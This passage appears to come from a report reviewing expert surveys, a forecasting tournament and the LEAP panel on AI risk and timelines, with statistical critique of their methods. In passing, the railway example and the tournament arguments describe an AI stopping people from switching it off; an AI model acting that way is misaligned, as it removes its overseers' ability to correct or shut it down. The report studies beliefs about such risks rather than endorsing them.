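Technical researchers are more hopeful about technical work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 specialists to rate 105 research areas on importance and on how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. Of the 53 who answered, 52 rated at least one area highly on both. Tests for dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of AI agents came near the top, and machine-learning theory came at the bottom. The two surveys don't really conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues offered no options outside technical research and counted any work that would significantly reduce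 the risk of harms killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion, which is far short of extinction.

Their ranking is fragile because respondents rated only the areas they knew. The top area, forecasting what new abilities larger models will have, got a perfect 5 for importance from three people. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen from first place to sixth.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found a similar order of preference among about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Most had responded to an open invitation on the web forum LessWrong. They were most excited about capability tests and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and least excited about theory. They also doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or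 covered the plausible approaches well. Researchers can therefore favor the same few directions even when they think the field is missing something.

Berg and colleagues, who work at the company AE Studio, also asked respondents to guess how the community as a whole would answer. The guesses about research directions were accurate, but several others weren't:

- Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, but thought that their colleagues did.
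- They generally thought that safety research and advancing AI's capabilities were compatible, but expected the community to think otherwise.
- They overestimated by about two and a half times how much the community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued work ethic, collaboration and people skills.

Bensinger had made a similar mistake. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a claim close to his question about research a probability above 10%. In his survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did, though he thinks opinion had partly shifted in the meantime. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* likewise reports that people its organisers talked to had very different intuitions about where the community stands. So a manager who chooses a "dissenter" by intuition may pick someone with an ordinary view, and a researcher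 who keeps quiet about a doubt may be in the majority. An anonymous survey of the team would be an easy way to find out.

Berg and colleagues report that men and women in the sample differed meaningfully on basic questions, including whether alignment requires an engineering background. At most about twenty respondents were women, so this is weak evidence that hiring by demographic background would also diversify beliefs.

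### Which arguments experts know

None of these surveys shows whether people outside the field are less worried because they have rejected its arguments or because they have never heard them. Field tried to find out in a 2025 survey, for which he emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. He mostly emailed people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn connections. About two thirds of the sample were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part.

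Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives six of them, slightly shortened, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
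| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

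Every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

The 77% agreement that researchers should be concerned (78% in Field's summary) is weaker evidence of concern than it looks. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Statements this broad are easy to accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

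Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a *controllable tool* tend to say that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. People who regard AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and want more caution. The evidence is a set of correlations between statements, some as weak as 0.25. These show that the beliefs tend to go together, but they don't establish that people fall into two camps, because a single scale with most people near the middle would produce them too.

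Respondents also rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four of them from the safety literature. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain sub-goals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI whose only goal is to run a railway on time has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't run the railway once it is off. Field writes in his summary that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" the term, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

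### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

People who knew the safety terms were more worried. 15% of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

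The link could easily run the other way, since people already worried about AI have a reason to read about safety. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so by Field's reasoning, their worry would come from not knowing enough about machine learning.

A person's job may also explain both their knowledge and their concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that the risks are overstated. The safety researchers' agreement was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than everyone else's. If their familiarity was also 1.5 standard deviations higher, which is a guess, then seven of them in a sample of 86 would produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among everyone else. Much of Field's result could therefore come from seven people on a safety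 fellowship.

Respondents could also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge, so at least 14% of the sample agreed while knowing almost nothing about the term "instrumental convergence". The three groups barely differ on this statement. They differ much more on whether we can always turn AIs off, which looks more like a crux than instrumental convergence does.

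Field also ran an experiment that could separate cause from correlation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings: Stuart Russell's summary of alignment fears, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario, or, as a control, a WIRED article on AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

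This is weak evidence that information makes no difference. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Comparing the final ratings of two groups that small would reliably detect only a shift of about one point on the five-point scale. Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier answers is more sensitive, but could still miss a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from months of study. Field suggests that the small shifts support the idea of robust worldviews, but a study of this size can't distinguish robust views from slightly movable ones. A better test would randomly offer a proper course to skeptical researchers and survey them again a year later.

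Researchers who know the arguments also disagree, which suggests that ignorance is at most part of the explanation. The summit attendees work on these risks for a living, and their estimates ran from 5% to 95%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the number is high partly because many interviewees were found through papers and workshops on AI that improves itself. The interviewees still disagreed about timing and about whether regulators should set "red lines", and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

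### Worried people join

A person who thinks that AI poses almost no danger has little reason to spend a career on preventing it. The field's median is therefore a poor estimate of what informed people in general believe, as an invented example shows. Take 1,000 people who have all studied the arguments carefully:

| P(doom) | Informed people | Share who join the field | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
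| 1% | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 250 | 6% | 15 |
| 40% | 150 | 20% | 30 |

The median informed person gives 1%, but the median person in the field gives 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. This difference doesn't show that the people in the field are wrong, since perhaps the 150 understood the arguments best. Estimating informed opinion at large from opinion in the field would require knowing the rates at which people join, which no survey here measures.

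The observed pattern is consistent with this account. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Learning more about the subject or adopting colleagues' views could produce the same gap, so the comparison can't show how much of it is due to selection.

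Selection probably affects timelines too. A commenter on the summit survey noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to feel that safety is pressing, and that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and don't attend such summits. When attendees gave the year by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, the middle half of their answers spanned five years. By another commenter's reading of AI Impacts' 2023 results, the middle half of machine-learning researchers' dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. AGI and full automation are defined differently, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference in spread. Employers that screen applicants for commitment to their mission may narrow the range further.

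Where an employer should look therefore depends on the kind of disagreement it wants. Safety researchers already disagree about which disaster is most likely and which work would help, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would be harder to find among them. Nobody in the 2026 survey gave less than 5%, whereas about half of AI Impacts' latest respondents gave less than 10%.

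## A forecasting tournament on existential risk

Respondents to the surveys described so far gave a number without debating it, so the results can't show whether their differences would persist after debate. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About 32 of the experts specialised in AI. For four months the participants read and answered each other's reasoning, and the institute offered money for changing other people's minds.

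The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives two aims for the tournament. One was to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and the other was to see whether people who forecast the next few years well hold a particular view of the long-run risks. If they did, that would be a reason to prefer that view when choosing between conflicting beliefs about AI.

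### From private forecasts to mixed teams

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning before its members gave their final forecasts. There were 59 questions, or 172 by the institute's count, which probably treats each deadline as a separate question.

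Each team also wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. A prize for simply changing minds would reward anyone who argued well for something false. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design paper from three months before the tournament, therefore propose to reward an argument only for making its readers more accurate. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a reader's forecast moves from $p$ to $p+\Delta$ after reading the argument. The argument then earns

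$$(p-y)^2-(p+\Delta-y)^2$$

averaged over all its readers. If a reader goes from 30% to 60% and the event happens, the argument earns 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. If the event doesn't happen, it loses 0.27.

This formula works only when the outcome is known, and outcomes for 2100 won't be known in time to pay anybody. So the institute tried giving bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what the others would forecast.

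### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Even in 2100, humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who gave extinction a 3% chance gave survival 97%, and someone who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%, so survival would favor the second forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

For deadlines after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends a version in which the organiser splits good forecasters into two teams and pays each person more the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

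Suppose Clara puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. If she answers 3%, she will be two percentage points off either way, for a penalty of 4. If she answers 10%, the penalty will be either 81 or 25, which averages 53. Her best answer is therefore 3%. Her own estimate matters only if it affects what she expects the other team to say. The rule rewards forecasters for knowing what a skilled group thinks. It also rewards them for knowing the truth if the group is close to the truth and they expect it to be.

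Karger and his co-authors argue that this will often be so, because forecasters with strong records expect each other to do the research, but they admit that other outcomes are possible. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of the three always does the serious work, and believe that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

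The last assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where capable people still reach very different answers after a lot of work. The paper also considers a forecaster with information that the other team lacks, who would do best to ignore it. Its remedy is large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with an untranslated article, the paper's example, but less with an unusual way of reasoning that others might read and reject.

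They tested the rule in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as oil prices and Covid cases at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for being closest to what happened, another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group entered a lottery. On a standardized scale of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group scored against events, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring against events.

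So paying people to predict what superforecasters would say worked nearly as well as paying them to predict actual outcomes. But the 17 superforecasters who also took part were more accurate on the main measure than any other group, so predicting their answers meant predicting something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 are also close to the truth.

### Does the rule reward conformity?

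Participants in the tournament didn't have to hide their dissent to do well under reciprocal scoring, which might otherwise concern an employer looking for dissenters. They gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, so Clara could enter 10% as her own view and 3% as her prediction without hurting her score. If she had been allowed only one answer, as in the 2021 experiment, she would have had to choose between giving her own view and trying to win the prize.

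The pressure returns if readers use the scores to decide whose own forecasts to believe. Hadshar, in an account of the AI results written with the institute, reports that the 16 superforecasters in the best fifth of reciprocal scorers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI before 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. For the five AI experts in the best fifth of experts, the median was 0.24%, against 3%. If people who predict other people's forecasts well also predict the future well, these results are a reason to worry less about AI.

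A less interesting explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If everyone does this, those with typical views will score best without any special insight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried others were. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting the views of superforecasters, a fairly small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the views of experts.

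Reciprocal scores are more useful for finding out who knows where their colleagues stand. As the last section described, safety researchers often don't know this. Someone who holds an unusual view but can predict the usual one at least knows what they disagree with.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Permanent loss of control to AI doesn't count as either if people stay alive. The table gives the median probability that AI causes each event by the end of the stated year.

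| Event | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', and by 2100 it is about 8 times. But the gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Moving from the superforecasters' 2100 median of 0.38% to the experts' 3% would take evidence about eight times as likely if extinction is coming by then as if it isn't.

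The experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their estimate for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a bit under a fifth. These rough comparisons suggest that the two groups differ only modestly over how often a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

The groups could disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive, about what it will do, or both. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The institute said that the superforecasters' doubts don't mainly come from expecting progress to slow. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes both accounts.

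A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

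The first row differs from the earlier table because it covers only people who answered the later survey. Assuming AGI shrinks the distance between the groups by only about a sixth in log-odds, which supports the institute. But McCluskey may have had in mind AI far beyond human ability, which this question doesn't test. The extra century narrows the gap more, bringing the medians to within a factor of about 2.3, so a good part of the disagreement seems to be about how long a disaster would take. The later questions weren't quite parallel, since they didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

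The teams' written arguments are consistent with this. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be hard because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and humans would defend themselves. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, that it could have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and that people would hand over critical systems for the sake of efficiency.

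The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the different risks. The exception was that, after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. They may have thought nuclear war was the larger danger but AI was more neglected. An employer who hired a superforecaster as a dissenter might therefore still agree with them about the next project.

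### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates differed far more within each group than between the group medians. For extinction by AI before 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Of the 29 AI experts who answered, two gave estimates orders of magnitude below the rest, which were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. An AI expert at the bottom of that range gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster, so a person's group was a poor predictor of their estimate.

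The figure of 100 billion exaggerates the practical disagreement, because most of the range lies among probabilities too small to affect anyone's decisions. The AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, a wider spread than for 2100, although the nearer date should be easier to judge. Much of that spread probably comes from how people handle very small numbers. Morris, looking back on the tournament with the institute, notes that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then to inflate them. The experts' range for 2100, from one in a thousand to near certainty, is much harder to dismiss.

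Fifteen participants specialized in existential risk in general. Their answers for 2100 differed by only one or two orders of magnitude, less than answers within the other groups did. We would expect this if people join the field because they already share a view of it, but a sample of fifteen is too small to establish that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. An apparent belief about AI may therefore partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. Asking about a few unrelated dangers too would help an employer who wants someone with different views about AI in particular.

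### Four months of argument

Morris reports that participants were nearly as far apart at the end of the tournament as at the start on the questions where they disagreed most, including extinction by AI. The organisers had expected debate to bring the forecasts together, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Participants could read each other's forecasts and reasons, but they still disagreed. Under the conditions of Aumann's theorem (section 1), they would have converged, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

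Karger and Rosenberg's paper favors a psychological explanation. When nobody will find out for decades who was right, people feel free to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. As evidence, the paper notes that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. This is suggestive, but a person could also believe, without contradiction, that AI will be safe for ten years and deadly in fifty.

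Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. They had a dozen teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. McCluskey says that the organisers asked people to work on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time for the few disagreements that mattered most.

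These complaints are plausible, so the tournament shows only that four months of written debate didn't work in this format and with these prizes. The institute's next study had smaller opposing groups work on their cruxes.

For measuring beliefs, the stalemate is fairly good news, because the differences lasted through four months of organised attempts to remove them.

### Who took part, and when

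The 3% median may not reflect what AI experts thought. Two analysts sorted applicants into experts and others by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disputes. McCluskey dealt with only a small part of the tournament, but he noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. The median came from 29 people, so recruiting a few different experts could have changed it noticeably.

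The institute also recruited heavily from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long been interested in existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This probably raised the experts' estimates and exaggerated the gap between the groups. Yet 3% isn't high for the field. The much larger sample of AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a median of 5%, though for a broader outcome that included permanent disempowerment.

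Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and so more easily convinced of strange dangers. Nobody measured the participants' personalities, so this is a guess.

The format of the answers could matter more than any of this. The "1 in X" format described in section 2 had a very large effect on members of the public. One of the institute's employees thought it would probably have affected the tournament's participants less, but the tournament didn't test this.

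The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some were soon out of date. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by July 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

Astral Codex Ten compares the results with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. But when the institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most stood by their answers. This suggests the tournament's date matters less than it seems to, at least for the risk estimates, although a few people's answers are weak evidence and AI has changed a great deal since.

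### Checking the forecasts against events

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks: three sets of test questions for language models, and the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

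| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because most of them reflect improvements in the same language models. If they were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65 (the product of one column divided by the product of the other). If they amount to a single piece of evidence of average strength, the factor is about 3.

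Applying that factor to the risk estimates would be a mistake, because the groups disagreed about extinction even when they assumed AGI, and benchmarks don't measure what a powerful AI would do to people. On some other technologies, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. A habit of expecting rapid change would have made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

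Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This gain comes from combining many answers, and doesn't show that people with different views work better together.

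The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

In the tournament, the best short-range forecasters gave neither mostly low nor mostly high estimates of the risk. Suppose an employer has one place to fill and two candidates, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20%. Nobody can check either number in time, but the employer can check the candidates' records on questions with known answers. If the best forecasters had mostly given low estimates, the employer could treat the 20% as a probable mistake, and if they had mostly given high ones, it could dismiss the 0.1%. Without such a pattern, a good record still shows that a candidate forecasts well, but it doesn't show which candidate's estimate to prefer.

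The test's design may partly explain why no correlation between skill and belief appeared. The participants were mostly similar in skill, which makes any such link hard to detect, and few of the 38 questions concerned AI. Even if the comparison included all 169 people, it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1, though one that weak would be of little use to an employer.

More questions will have answers in 2030, but many of them won't distinguish between the camps. As Morris points out, an event that worried and unworried people both expect by 2030 can't show which of them is right about 2100. The two groups did differ on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1.

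## A repeated panel of experts, forecasters and the public

In June 2025 the institute behind the tournament started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute sends the same people five or six forecasting questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues, who run the panel, dropped the tournament's teams and discussions because debate had resolved so few disagreements. They also require panelists to answer all or nearly all of the questions, which makes the answers easier to compare.

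### Who answers

The panel includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys, or waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would likely consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading or well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. When too few people joined, it extended the lists. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the extended lists completed a survey, but only about 3.5% of those in industry did.

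Invitees could also recommend other people, and the institute asked for two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. An employer looking for dissenters could ask its staff the same question, though they could only name people they already know of.

Those who joined weren't typical of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the list but 28% of the respondents, while staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the list but 8% of the respondents. The institute corrects for this by *raking*, a method from opinion polling that adjusts people's weights until the weighted sample matches the list on every chosen trait. If ties to effective altruism were the only mismatch, each person with such ties would get a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else would get 86/72, or about 1.2.

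The weights barely moved most of the experts' medians, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations. But weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. If the few company employees who joined are unusually cautious about AI, giving each of them more than double weight makes the sample less representative.

### Paying for honest ranges

For quantities such as investment or electricity use, each panelist usually gives a 25th percentile (a value they think the outcome has a one in four chance of falling below), a median and a 75th percentile. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

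Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. If $q$ is the answer a panelist gives for the percentile $\tau$ (0.25 for the lower figure) and $y$ is what happens, the penalty is

$$L=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For the lower figure, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the answer is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. Raising the answer slightly therefore loses three times as much if the outcome is below it as it gains if the outcome is above it. The two balance when the panelist thinks the outcome is three times as likely to be above the answer as below it, so the best answer is the panelist's real 25th percentile. This is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

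How the institute pays out the prizes also matters. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast is more likely to come first.

### Half doubt, half disagreement

One question was what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's central estimate was 18%, with a quarter of experts at 9% or below and a quarter at 30% or above. That spread shows how much the experts disagreed. Each expert also gave lower and upper figures to show their own uncertainty, and the medians of these were 9% and 28%. The two ranges are almost equally wide, so a typical expert's uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement among experts.

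For a more exact comparison, Murphy and colleagues find the probability curve that best matches each person's three figures. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. They then average the curves, using the panel weights, to get a *pooled distribution*.

For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The distribution's standard deviation is 22 percentage points, so its variance is 484. By the formula from section 1, 53% of this variance comes from within-person uncertainty and 47% from between-person disagreement. These shares correspond to standard deviations of roughly 16 points for the experts' own curves and roughly 15 for the means of those curves.

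Across all the questions that collected such ranges, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and doubt for 49%. The balance depends on the question and the date. For work hours, disagreement's share rises from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. For the percentage of new drug revenue that comes from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement's share falls from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63% across all questions, perhaps because some people gave overconfident or careless answers.

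Several features of the method could push the 51% up or down:

- If experts are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, the calculation understates their doubt and makes disagreement look more important.
- Panelists give no figures beyond their 25th and 75th percentiles, so the ends of each curve are guesses.
- Everyone sees the same background data, which probably brings answers closer together. For work hours the institute showed panelists a starting figure of 2%, while a later version of the source study implies about 4%.

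None of the questions behind the 51% concerned catastrophe, so the figure can't be carried over to P(doom).

Some of the measured disagreement is about how to interpret the question rather than about AI. Panelists estimated the chance that AI will solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famously hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. In their written reasons, people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while people with low forecasts tended to require a contribution that humans couldn't have made alone. Many people with low forecasts also mentioned that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they thought the earlier deadlines of 2027 and 2030 were nearly impossible to meet.

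Murphy and colleagues dropped another question, about AI in school classrooms, because panelists had read it in opposite ways. An employer who compared candidates' numbers without asking for their reasons could easily hire someone just because they had read a question differently.

### Comparing the professions

The panel's most useful result for hiring is that the four professions' forecasts rarely differed by a statistically significant amount. Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference.

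If the professions held identical views, about 20 comparisons would cross the 5% threshold by chance. Murphy and colleagues consider the 32 that did similar to that number. It is somewhat higher, but the comparisons reuse the same people and closely related answers, so chance could easily produce a cluster of extra differences. Either way, the result gives little support to the popular idea that economists are skeptical about AI and company employees are enthusiastic.

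Each comparison has low statistical power, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. With roughly 70 people in a group, a test reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or larger. If the real difference were a fifth of a standard deviation, the test would detect it only about one time in five.

The 408 comparisons together are more informative than any one of them. If a typical pair of professions differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, around 80 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. Even a difference of half a standard deviation between two professions would leave about 94% of the variance within each profession. The comparisons could therefore have missed small differences because of low power, but probably not differences large enough to make profession a good substitute for belief.

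An employer who adds an economist to a team of computer scientists should therefore expect about the same forecast on these questions as another computer scientist would give. The economist may still bring different methods or reach the same forecast by different reasoning, which comparing the numbers wouldn't reveal. But an employer who wants a range of expectations about AI would do better to choose four computer scientists with different forecasts than to pick one person at random from each profession.

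This applies to questions about capabilities, investment and adoption. It may not apply to questions about danger, on which the few safety researchers in Field's survey held clearly different views from academics and industry staff. LEAP's four categories don't separate safety researchers from other computer scientists or policy specialists, so its data can't be used to check that result.

Superforecasters and the public differed from the experts more often. Superforecasters predicted significantly less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%. The public predicted less progress in 71% and more in 21%.

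| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of new drug revenue from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

As the second row shows, a superforecaster wouldn't be a dependable skeptic, because the same person can expect slow progress on roads and fast progress in laboratories.

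### Timelines in 2026

The AGI forecasts in section 1 come from wave 8, in which the Forecasting Research Institute also put the question to superforecasters. Their median date, assuming that AGI arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 said 2033, but they were asked about a looser definition of AGI and were not told to assume that it arrives this century.

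Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would outdo almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. They also quote Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. Murphy and colleagues note that financial incentives may influence such statements. But the panel's dates could also be too late, since both experts and superforecasters in the tournament underestimated AI's progress.

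### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

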